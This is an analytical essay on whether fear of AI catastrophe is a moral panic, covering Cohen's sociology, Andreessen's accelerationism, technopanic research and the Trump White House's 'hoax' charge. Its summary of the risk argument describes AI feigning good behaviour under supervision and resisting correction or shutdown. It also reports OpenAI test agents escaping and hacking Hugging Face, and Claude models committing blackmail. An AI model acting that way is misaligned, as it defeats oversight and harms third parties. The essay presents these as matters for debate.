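# Calling Fear of AI Catastrophe a Moral Panic

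## What a moral panic is, and which fears about AI are called one

In *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering* (September 2026), the American conservative commentator Josh Hammer described the fear of AI as a moral panic. He found it unusual that industry leaders were fanning a panic "ignited by their own product".

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm, out of proportion to the actual danger, about a supposed threat to society. The term comes from sociology and has become a common response to people who warn that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it in a widely read 2023 essay. Other critics call the warnings hysteria, hype, a hoax or Luddism, sometimes all in one article, although these are quite different accusations. To judge any of them, a reader needs to know what sociologists meant by "moral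 panic" and exactly what the people who warn about AI fear.

### Clacton, Easter 1964

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the concept of moral panic its first full treatment in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He based it on disturbances at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, over the cold Easter bank holiday of 1964. Young people from London and the nearby counties had gathered there. They were bored, and rumours spread that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. A few groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones. They broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. The police, unprepared and short of men, arrested 97 people. The local authority put the damage at £513.

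The next morning every national newspaper but one gave the story a leading report. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen compared the coverage with court records, local papers and his own interviews. Of the 24 people the police finally charged, only about a tenth faced charges involving violence; one of the others had stolen half a pint of petrol, and another had obtained an ice cream by fraud. The papers described gangs of Mods, who rode scooters, and Rockers, who rode motorcycles, but Cohen found loose crowds in which the rivalry between Londoners and locals mattered more. The publicity then helped harden the division between Mods and Rockers, and at later holidays people came to the seaside partly to watch the trouble. The two groups became what Cohen called folk devils, "visible reminders of what we should not be".

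Cohen acknowledged that the weekend at Clacton was unpleasant and sometimes frightening, but his subject was the gap between the event and the reaction to it.

### The five criteria, and the one that matters

In 1994 the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist. A moral panic, on their account, has five features:

- *concern*: people become markedly more anxious about the behaviour of some group;
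- *hostility*: they grow more hostile to that group, which takes the role of folk devil;
- *consensus*: they widely agree that the threat is real and serious;
- *disproportion*: their concern goes beyond what a realistic appraisal could sustain;
- *volatility*: the alarm erupts suddenly, and may subside just as fast.

Four of the five features of a moral panic can also appear in response to a real danger. After a terrorist attack, people suddenly become anxious and angry, and most of them agree that something must be done. Only the fifth feature, disproportion, separates a panic from justified alarm, so anyone who calls a fear a moral panic has to show that it is out of proportion to the danger.

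Disproportion is also the criterion that critics of the concept attack most. Erich Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, defended it with the case of LSD in the 1960s. The press falsely reported that the drug damaged chromosomes and that six young users had stared at the sun until they went blind. The chair of a New Jersey commission called LSD a greater danger than the Vietnam War. Alcohol was doing proven harm to unborn children but caused far less outcry. Goode argued that LSD drew far more alarm than things that did as much damage or more, not that it was harmless. Cohen made a similar case with a hypothetical example. If about 200 asylum seekers a year enter a country on false claims, talk of a "flood" is out of proportion.

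Both arguments work because somebody can count the harm, which is impossible for a catastrophe that has not happened and would happen only once. David Garland (2008) noted in *On the concept of moral panic* that disputes over proportion tend to be hard to settle because the thing in dispute usually includes "the size of a potential threat". Anyone who calls the fear of AI catastrophe a panic therefore needs an estimate of the danger from somewhere else. Goode offers some outward clues, such as false atrocity stories, overheated language and campaigners who attach their own causes to the alarm. These clues help identify bad reporting, but they are a weaker test of the danger, since heated language and opportunists also turn up in real emergencies.

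It is unclear whether the word "moral" fits fear of AI catastrophe. Cohen excluded the British scare over mad cow disease from his category because people saw it mainly as a technical risk rather than the result of someone's wickedness. Garland similarly distinguished disapproval of conduct from fear of material hazards such as nuclear accidents, but he warned against drawing the line too sharply, because arguments about hazards often become arguments about how people ought to live. Fear of losing control of AI looks at first more like fear of a nuclear accident than fear of the Mods. Goode found it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, but public anger at AI companies could turn them into one.

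### A word for dismissing people

Garland's main complaint was that since 1972 "moral panic" had turned from a strictly defined concept into "a rhetorical move in cultural politics". In a 2007 talk at the British Academy, Garland granted that public debate needs a reply of this kind, because the mass media do exaggerate. But people in the middle of an alarm do not describe themselves as panicking, and anyone who applies the word to them has already decided that they are overreacting.

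Two of Garland's examples show how much the use of the term "moral panic" depends on the person applying it. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to debunk the claim that child pornography was a major problem on the internet. He concluded instead that the problem was real and that the public had neglected it. In Garland's view, the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met all five criteria for a moral panic. Six months after the attacks, a journalist asked several leading scholars of moral panics whether the reaction was one. They agreed that it fitted the model in most respects, but all deliberately avoided the term. Garland thought their reason was mainly ethical, because they did not want to act as sceptics amid so much grief.

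Cohen addressed the same problem in his introduction to the 2002 edition. He wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated it, compared with either better evidence or more serious problems, but not that it is unreal or that they are deluded. He thought the criticism that the term was "a mere political epithet" deserved more attention than it got. Left-liberal writers had mostly used it against conservative worries about crime, drugs and the young. Cohen described one view that conservatives could never be expected to use it against left-liberals in return, but Hammer's column is evidence against that view.

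Cohen also thought that some dangers get too little alarm. Much of his later work was about denial, which he divided into three forms: claiming that nothing happened, that what happened is not what you think, or that it happened but was not really bad. He wrote that his own politics meant encouraging "something like moral panics" about massacres and torture, which newspapers passed over while they gave space to a footballer's ankle. His examples have nothing to do with technology, but they show that he meant the concept to be used alongside the question of whether people are taking a threat too lightly.

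### What the warnings say

Concerned researchers, meaning those who think catastrophic risk from AI is serious enough to act on now, differ on many details, but their core argument has about five steps.

1. Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. The argument assumes that they, or others, will succeed.
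2. Engineers do not write the aims of such a system into it line by line. They train it, which means adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its behaviour scores well. Behaviour that scores well in training can come from aims other than the intended ones, and nobody has a reliable way to check.
3. Whatever a system ends up aiming at, certain things help: money, computing power, influence, and not being switched off or retrained.
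4. A system that could work this out would have a reason to behave well under supervision and to resist correction once resistance was likely to succeed.
5. If it were more capable than the people supervising it, and ran in many copies at once, they might be unable to regain control. Human deaths could then follow as a side effect of its using land, energy and materials for something else. The argument does not need a machine that hates anybody.

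Some researchers describe a catastrophe in which AI never rebels. In their scenario, companies, armies and governments hand it one decision after another, because it decides faster and more cheaply, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Others worry more that people would use such systems to do harm, for example by making biological weapons.

The best-known public version of the warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who thought extinction unlikely could sign it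 if they also thought it worth serious effort to prevent.

Much of what critics attack is stronger than that. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, criticizes talk of a ten per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, was answering Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said in a television interview that the human species might not be here in five years. The five-year warning can be out of proportion even if the 2023 version is quite reasonable, so it matters which one a critic is addressing.

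### Four accusations

The words that critics use fall into four groups, and each group needs its own kind of evidence.

| Words | What the speaker asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Panic, hysteria | The fear is irrational, or far larger than the danger | An independent estimate of the danger, well below the level of alarm |
| Hype | AI cannot do what the warnings assume, and will not soon | Tests of what AI systems can do and how fast they improve |
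| Hoax, scheme | The people giving the warnings do not believe them | Private statements, or conduct that makes no sense if the fear is sincere |
| Luddite | The fear is really hostility to progress | A record of opposing other useful technologies |

Critics who call fear of AI catastrophe a panic usually compare it to earlier fears. Michael Lind's essay *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) makes the comparison in its headline. Mueller, who in 2006 had called the American response to terrorism overblown, lists earlier people who predicted catastrophe, including H. G. Wells and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war. Such a list is a fair reason to be wary of confident predictions, but it contains no information about AI, and the five-step argument does not depend on those earlier predictions.

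The hype charge disputes the first step, that AI will become that capable, and the other four steps depend on it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Marcus calls it an absurd fantasy but insists that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, so a critic can make the charge without thinking AI is safe.

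Calling the fear a "hoax" or a "scheme" is a claim about the motives of the people who voice it, rather than about machines. Posts from the Trump White House used the word "hoax" in September 2026. *The death of humanity*, an article by the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026), contains a milder form of the accusation. It opens with the claim that everyone selling the story of humanity's end "is selling you something". Calling someone a "Luddite" is also a claim about motives, but the supposed motive is dislike of technology rather than gain. The name comes from English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and historians no longer accept the picture of them that the insult assumes.

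Some of these accusations are incompatible. A person running a hoax is lying about the fear, so they are not in a panic. Messer expects "the most magical age in human history", which presumably requires very powerful AI, while a critic who says "hype" doubts that such AI is coming. New evidence that AI systems are improving quickly would weaken the hype charge, but it would not weaken Messer's optimism and might even support it.

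A critic can avoid the contradictions by accusing different people of different things. Hammer does this when he says industry leaders are fanning a panic among everyone else. The British journalist George Pitcher (2026) separates the charges less clearly in *AI alarmism is all too human*. He calls the alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism", and a few lines later says that people in the industry tell scare stories whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. An executive who did that would be neither hysterical nor a Luddite. Pitcher must therefore be describing at least two groups, insiders who do not mean what they say and a public that believes them. He leaves out anyone inside the industry who is sincerely afraid.

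## The accelerationist and techno-optimist case that AI fear is a panic

In his version of the charge, Marc Andreessen accepts that some insiders are sincerely afraid. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the sincere people "Baptists" and thought most of them naive. The essay contains most of the arguments still used by accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, and techno-optimists, who think restraining technology does more harm than good.

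Andreessen begins by arguing that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health and income to parenting, and that AI would give everyone more of it. He therefore calls building AI a "moral obligation". If he is right, fear that slows AI down leaves people poorer and sicker, and anyone who spreads that fear needs good reasons.

### How the essay gets to "panic"

Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic. He names electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and points to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old press clippings about such fears. The clippings are evidence that many technologies set off panics, but not that every important one did, because the archive leaves out technologies that alarmed nobody. Andreessen adds that plenty of new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there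 is nothing to worry about. How much past panics should lower anyone's estimate of the danger from AI is a separate question.

Andreessen then describes a moral panic as "by its very nature irrational", because it inflates a possibly reasonable worry into hysteria and so makes serious problems harder to deal with. This is close to the sociologists' definition, and Andreessen must likewise show that the alarm exceeds the danger. Here he only asserts that there is a panic: "And wow do we have a full-blown moral panic about AI right now." The support for that claim has to come from his later argument that the danger is not real.

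Later that month, in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, he compared the mood to the Salem witch trials and "COVID hysteria". He said he had to speak up because the hysteria was engulfing policymaking.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983, the American economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked inside federal regulatory agencies, published the model that Andreessen uses. Yandle's example was the laws in parts of the American South that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not have to cooperate. Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason for the law, and bootleggers had a financial reason to support it. A rule with both kinds of supporter is more likely to pass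 and last, and its details may suit the bootleggers, who in this case wanted a ban on sales but would have been ruined by a law that stopped people from drinking.

Andreessen uses Prohibition in the 1920s as an analogy. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are the chief executives who would profit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture. His example is banking after the 2008 crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger. He asserts that the same thing is happening in AI regulation, but he names no bill, clause or company.

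Andreessen also applies Yandle's term "bootlegger" too broadly. He writes that people who earn a salary studying AI risk are "paid to be doomers", and so are probably bootleggers. But bootleggers in Yandle's model profit from the rule itself, so a minister whose congregation pays him to preach against alcohol still counts as a Baptist.

None of this affects whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol wrecked lives regardless of who profited from the Sunday laws. Andreessen accepts this, writing that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right" and that impugning people's motives is not enough. The model fits opponents of regulation just as well, since an investor in AI start-ups gains when a costly rule fails. The essay contains little evidence about who actually profits from the warnings.

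### "AI doesn't want"

Andreessen's main answer to the fear of extinction is that it rests on a category error, because it gives AI a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that billions of years of evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

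Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because only living things that evolved have them. Hardly anyone disputes that AI is not alive, so the argument depends on the claim that only evolved living things have goals, which Andreessen states without defending.

Six weeks earlier, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had written in *Time* that if a superintelligence wiped out humanity, it would probably be because it had "turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours", not because it was malicious or conscious. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reprints the sentence as an example of extreme rhetoric, but it is also the most direct reply to the category-error claim. In Tegmark's sense, a system can have a goal without having feelings, as long as it picks actions that tend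 to bring about some result and looks for another route when the first is blocked. A chess program that takes your queen fits this definition even though it has no desires, while a toaster does not. Training can produce such behaviour, as evolution did, because it also keeps whatever scores well and discards the rest.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Yildirim (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI called the agents "rogue", while the state of California, which is suing the company, calls that a myth and blames corporate irresponsibility. Neither explanation requires the software to have been alive.

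Tegmark's reply rebuts the claim that catastrophe is impossible in principle, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely. Whether trained systems will persistently pursue harmful goals, and whether people could stop them, depends on facts about those systems. Andreessen assumes the answer when he describes AI as "controlled by people."

His case is stronger when he asks what would falsify the fear and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Those are fair questions, and some warnings are too vague for anyone to answer them. But he does not say what would change his own mind either.

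### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Andreessen gives three explanations for why some of the people who built AI are afraid of it. He says some are boasting, and quotes a remark that he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Others, he says, make a living from the fear, and the rest have joined a cult. To support the cult claim, he takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserts AI into it in brackets. In his version, the upheaval is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events are bans and airstrikes on datacenters, and the reward for believers is that others admit they were right.

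Fear of AI does partly resemble a panic, and at least one prominent person on the worried side admits it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

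An outsider can use the comparison to weigh testimony. When people in a close-knit group learn a belief mainly from one another, agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent judgments. An outsider can also watch how the group treats doubters and whether it quietly sets a new date when a predicted one passes.

Andreessen's comparison of AI fear to millenarian belief cannot show that the fear is unfounded. People who warned of nuclear war in the 1950s also predicted an end, saw themselves as a minority who understood, and proposed drastic remedies, yet the bombs they feared were real. The comparison is also inexact in places. Millenarian believers usually expect to survive the upheaval and enter a better world, while concerned researchers expect to die with everyone else if the worst happens, and are trying to prevent it. Some of these researchers do expect something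 close to paradise if AI goes well, which is more like millenarian belief.

Techno-optimism has a similar form. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is a creed in which line after line begins "We believe". Andreessen called AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and predicted an endless upward spiral of growth, though he denied being a utopian. The resemblance proves nothing against him or the people he calls a cult.

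Even in 2023, Andreessen granted that the supposed cult had drawn in "some actual industry experts". In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed the essay, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Politicians to Humanity*. Clark, in an AI newsletter, described a statement in which about 1,337 employees, including senior people at all the major Western labs, asked the American government to help them pace progress. Wide support does not make a belief true, but support across rival companies makes it harder to dismiss the belief as that of a cult.

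### The manifesto, "decels" and "doomers"

In the manifesto, Andreessen went beyond calling the fear mistaken and wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, so preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". He said he believed in "accelerationism", which he defined as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, he said his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people. He listed "existential risk" among those ideas, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle", the rule that makers of a new technology should show that it is safe before releasing it.

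Fortune (2023) called the manifesto effective-accelerationist. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had begun the year before among pseudonymous Twitter accounts. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. E/acc's best-known founder, who posted as "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Many in e/acc see the growth of intelligence and energy use as a natural tendency that people should help along.

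Accelerationists call an opponent a "decel", short for decelerationist. The label depends on what people want to slow down, whatever their reasons. A scientist who wants more nuclear power stations, quicker approval of new drugs and a pause in training the largest AI models is a decel. "Doomer" is used just as loosely. Most people use it for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but in the June essay Andreessen also applied it to people who worry about hate speech from chatbots and people who expect AI to destroy jobs. A reader who finds the prediction about jobs unconvincing may then discount the argument about losing control of AI, which has different premises.

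### Technopanic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley are more careful. Weiss-Blatt studies technology journalism, while Thierer and Barkley work respectively at the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two American policy groups that favour light regulation. The three say at the start that calling a reaction a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless. They also say that many critics of AI are level-headed, and they object only to the tactics of the other critics.

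Thierer defined technopanics in 2013 as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. That definition leaves out disproportion, so it would also cover an intense response to a real emergency. The disproportion has to come from two tactics, fear appeals and threat inflation. A fear appeal tries to persuade people by frightening them, while threat inflation describes a danger as bigger or closer than a disinterested look at the evidence would support. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list signs for recognising a technopanic in print, including talk of godlike machines, references to *The Terminator*, sympathy for violence, and silence about the drawbacks of proposed remedies. Like Goode's outward clues, these signs help a reader spot bad arguments, but they do not measure the threat, and the paper does not estimate it.

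The paper is strongest on the press. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. A column about "God-like AI" was the most-read story in the *Financial Times* on the day it appeared. Newsrooms with shrinking budgets need that traffic, so extreme claims get more space than their evidence justifies. The paper also draws on interviews by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec with early signatories of a March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Most interviewees did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and one said he disagreed with almost every line. That is good evidence that a long list of names can make a fear look more widely shared than it is, but weak evidence about the single-sentence statement of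 May 2023, whose only stated concern about AI was extinction.

The figures on public opinion and legislation are weaker evidence.

| What they count | Figures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Americans very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race (Monmouth) | 44% in 2015, 56% in 2023 | Monmouth published the second poll in February 2023, before either open letter |
| Americans more concerned than excited about growing use of AI (Pew) | 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 | The question was about AI in general, not extinction |
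| AI bills in the United States | Over 90 by midsummer 2023; nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024 | The totals do not separate bills about catastrophe from bills about other harms |

Concern in Pew's polling rose by 14 points during the months of heaviest coverage, which fits their account. But people were also using ChatGPT for the first time then, and the poll cannot separate the two influences. As for the bills, the paper's examples of government action include Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT over privacy and a senator's proposals about children and personal data.

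### What the alarm is supposed to cost

The charge that delaying AI is "a form of murder" rests on the lives AI could have saved. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in a hundred, a year's delay would mean about 600,000 preventable deaths. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent, arguing that fear of the bomb spread to reactors and left several decades of cheap energy unused.

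The same arithmetic shows that the argument depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a delay that causes 600,000 deaths is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about one in 270. An accelerationist can reply that a delay would not lower the risk at all, or would raise it by letting China get ahead, which Andreessen calls the greatest risk. Both replies are serious, but the deaths from delay can't settle the question without an estimate of the risk, and Andreessen treats it as zero in the essay.

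In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. Their firm opposed California's SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic harms and keep the means to shut a model down. Start-ups rarely spend that much on training, so the firm was mostly concerned about indirect effects on them. It argued that the bill could make companies liable for what other people did with models released for anyone to download, and that companies would then stop releasing models that start-ups build on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

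Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite Europe as a warning. They attribute the small size of its digital industry to precautionary rules, though scarcer venture capital and a market split by language could explain much of it too. Fear of extinction explains little of the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and most of its duties concern uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Lawmakers added the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models during the alarm of 2023, and an accelerationist could fairly blame those rules on that alarm.

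Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic researchers worried about AI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should agree to stop large training runs and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2019 talk that preventing some technological catastrophes might take constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through a camera worn as a necklace, though he admitted that this carried huge risks. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues answer that a world government strong enough to enforce such measures would itself be a catastrophic risk. This is their best point because it holds even if the danger from AI is real, but it doesn't apply to milder measures such as compulsory testing.

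Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the AI-risk "cult" was already calling for physical violence. Yudkowsky had proposed military enforcement of an international agreement, which is alarming but is not a call for private attacks. In a passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel came closer by suggesting that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI.

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man at OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. The charges include two counts of attempted murder. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that, according to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed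 AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" and made threats against Altman. The allegations tie the attack directly to the fear of extinction.

About two years earlier, he had also joined the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of his 34 or so messages openly called for violence, although it had flagged one as ambiguous. It also warned, according to The Decoder (2026), that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to raise them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack.

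Other violence that spring had less to do with fear of extinction. Someone fired shots at Altman's home within days of the petrol bomb attack, but the authorities linked only the petrol bomb to hatred of AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*. A few days before, someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. There is therefore at least one apparent case of alarm feeding violence, and anyone who speaks to the public about extinction has reason to choose words carefully. The petrol bomb attack doesn't show whether the alarm is exaggerated, because a true warning can also move somebody to violence.

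### Andreessen in 2026

In 2023 Andreessen described AI as "a computer program like any other". According to Hale's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026), Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan in the spring of 2026 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, had arrived about three months earlier. He still expects the effects to be overwhelmingly good. His case can therefore no longer draw on doubts about what AI can do, and rests on the claim that very capable machines will stay under human control.

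He also blames the people who warn about AI for some of its bad behaviour. He says Anthropic traced episodes of blackmail by its Claude models to writing about dangerous AI in their training data, and he concludes that the doomers caused the behaviour. If that is correct, the warnings have done a further harm. But in making this claim he also concedes that a model can pick up harmful behaviour in training that its makers never intended, which is the second step of the argument he rejects.

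Andreessen told the interviewer Lenny Rachitsky in January 2026 that without AI, "we'd be in a panic right now" about slow growth and a shrinking workforce. In June, in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a podcast whose title borrows the slang for a person's estimate of the odds of AI catastrophe, he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, including regulation. Another investor, David Sacks, has made a harsher version of that complaint from inside the Trump administration.

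The milder version has supporters outside the accelerationist camp. In *Some of All Fears*, a column on technology and the news, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but described the previous ten days of public conversation about it as "absurd and irresponsible". A researcher concerned about AI could agree with both judgments.

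## The White House case that the alarm is a scheme or a hoax

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*, was Donald Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He opposed new regulation throughout the period from August 2025 to September 2026, but his explanation of why other people wanted it changed from error to organised deceit. In August 2025 he said that the people who feared AI had got it wrong. By September 2026 he was suggesting that somebody had staged the year's most widely read warning, and Trump was calling the fear a hoax.

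### Sacks's statements, August 2025 to August 2026

Sacks wrote on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had expected a sudden "takeoff", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it leaves its rivals, and then humanity, behind. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists Sacks's reasons for disagreeing. He argued that five American companies were competing at the frontier, with models that scored about the same on standard tests and kept overtaking one another. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and he expected start-ups to build specialised products on top of the general models. He added that people still had to give the models context, prompt them and check the results, and that the models were "still at zero"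 at setting their own objectives.

These claims about machines and markets were checkable and did not accuse anyone of lying. But they addressed only one scenario. Five companies with models of similar strength could each still lose control of one, and the rivalry that Sacks welcomed gives them a reason to cut testing short. His remark about objectives bears more directly on the fear, but it described the models of that summer. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not asked them to.

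In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. His charge was about Anthropic's motive, and whether it was true did not depend on whether Clark had good reason to be afraid.

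A month later Sacks extended the charge from one company to a network he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that a few rich donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the three writers on technopanic, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules on AI or a halt to its development. She traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was by far the largest.

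The funding is large and comes from few people, which matters when counting how many organisations agree. Sacks added that the money had bought propaganda. Some of the money paid for technical research instead. As evidence that the propaganda had worked, he cited a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. Countries can differ on that for many reasons, and worry about AI was already common in Monmouth's 2015 poll, when the field had very little money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's worries are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

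At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks warned about the effects of AI pessimism rather than alleging a plot behind it. He called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that a "fit of pessimism" could lose America the race with China, especially if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, also quoted him as saying that optimism about AI was much lower "in Western countries" generally. That observation is hard to reconcile with the November theory, because a network built to change American opinion would also have had to depress opinion in much of the West.

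The argument with Anthropic resumed in August 2026, when Gavin Baker, an investor, said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. He then wrote that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said models would have to wait for approval while China operated without such constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, also quoted Sacks as saying that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". A year earlier, Sacks had described artificial general intelligence as overhyped.

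### How rules could shut out smaller companies

The most persuasive version of the regulatory capture charge does not require anyone to be lying. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that AI could be catastrophic, and both have asked governments to act. Complying with a rule has fixed costs, such as lawyers, safety staff, tests and paperwork. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, so those costs would be tiny for it, while a start-up with ten employees might not survive them. If the rule also requires approval before release, the start-up has nothing to sell while it waits. If liability ends the free release of models, as Andreessen's firm feared with SB 1047, the users of those models will have to buy from a company like Anthropic. An executive who sincerely fears AI may also find it easy to believe that AI is safest when his own company controls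 it.

How far this applies depends on the rule. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to support proposals that slow the largest developers and spare smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below some level of revenue or training cost. Readers can check this claim against each bill. Kahn objected to describing regulation as a queue, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow food safety and labour rules. He conceded that large chains find compliance easier. His comparison shows that rules and competition can coexist, but Sacks's complaint about queues depends on how long a serious safety test of a frontier model would take, and nobody yet knows whether that would be a day or a year.

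This argument is weak support for calling the alarm a hoax, because a company can want a rule that favours it and still believe in the danger.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for roughly four months. He had spent about three years in AI research, starting at OpenAI. In a post on X he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the technology's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. The post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with similar earlier posts by departing researchers. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million.

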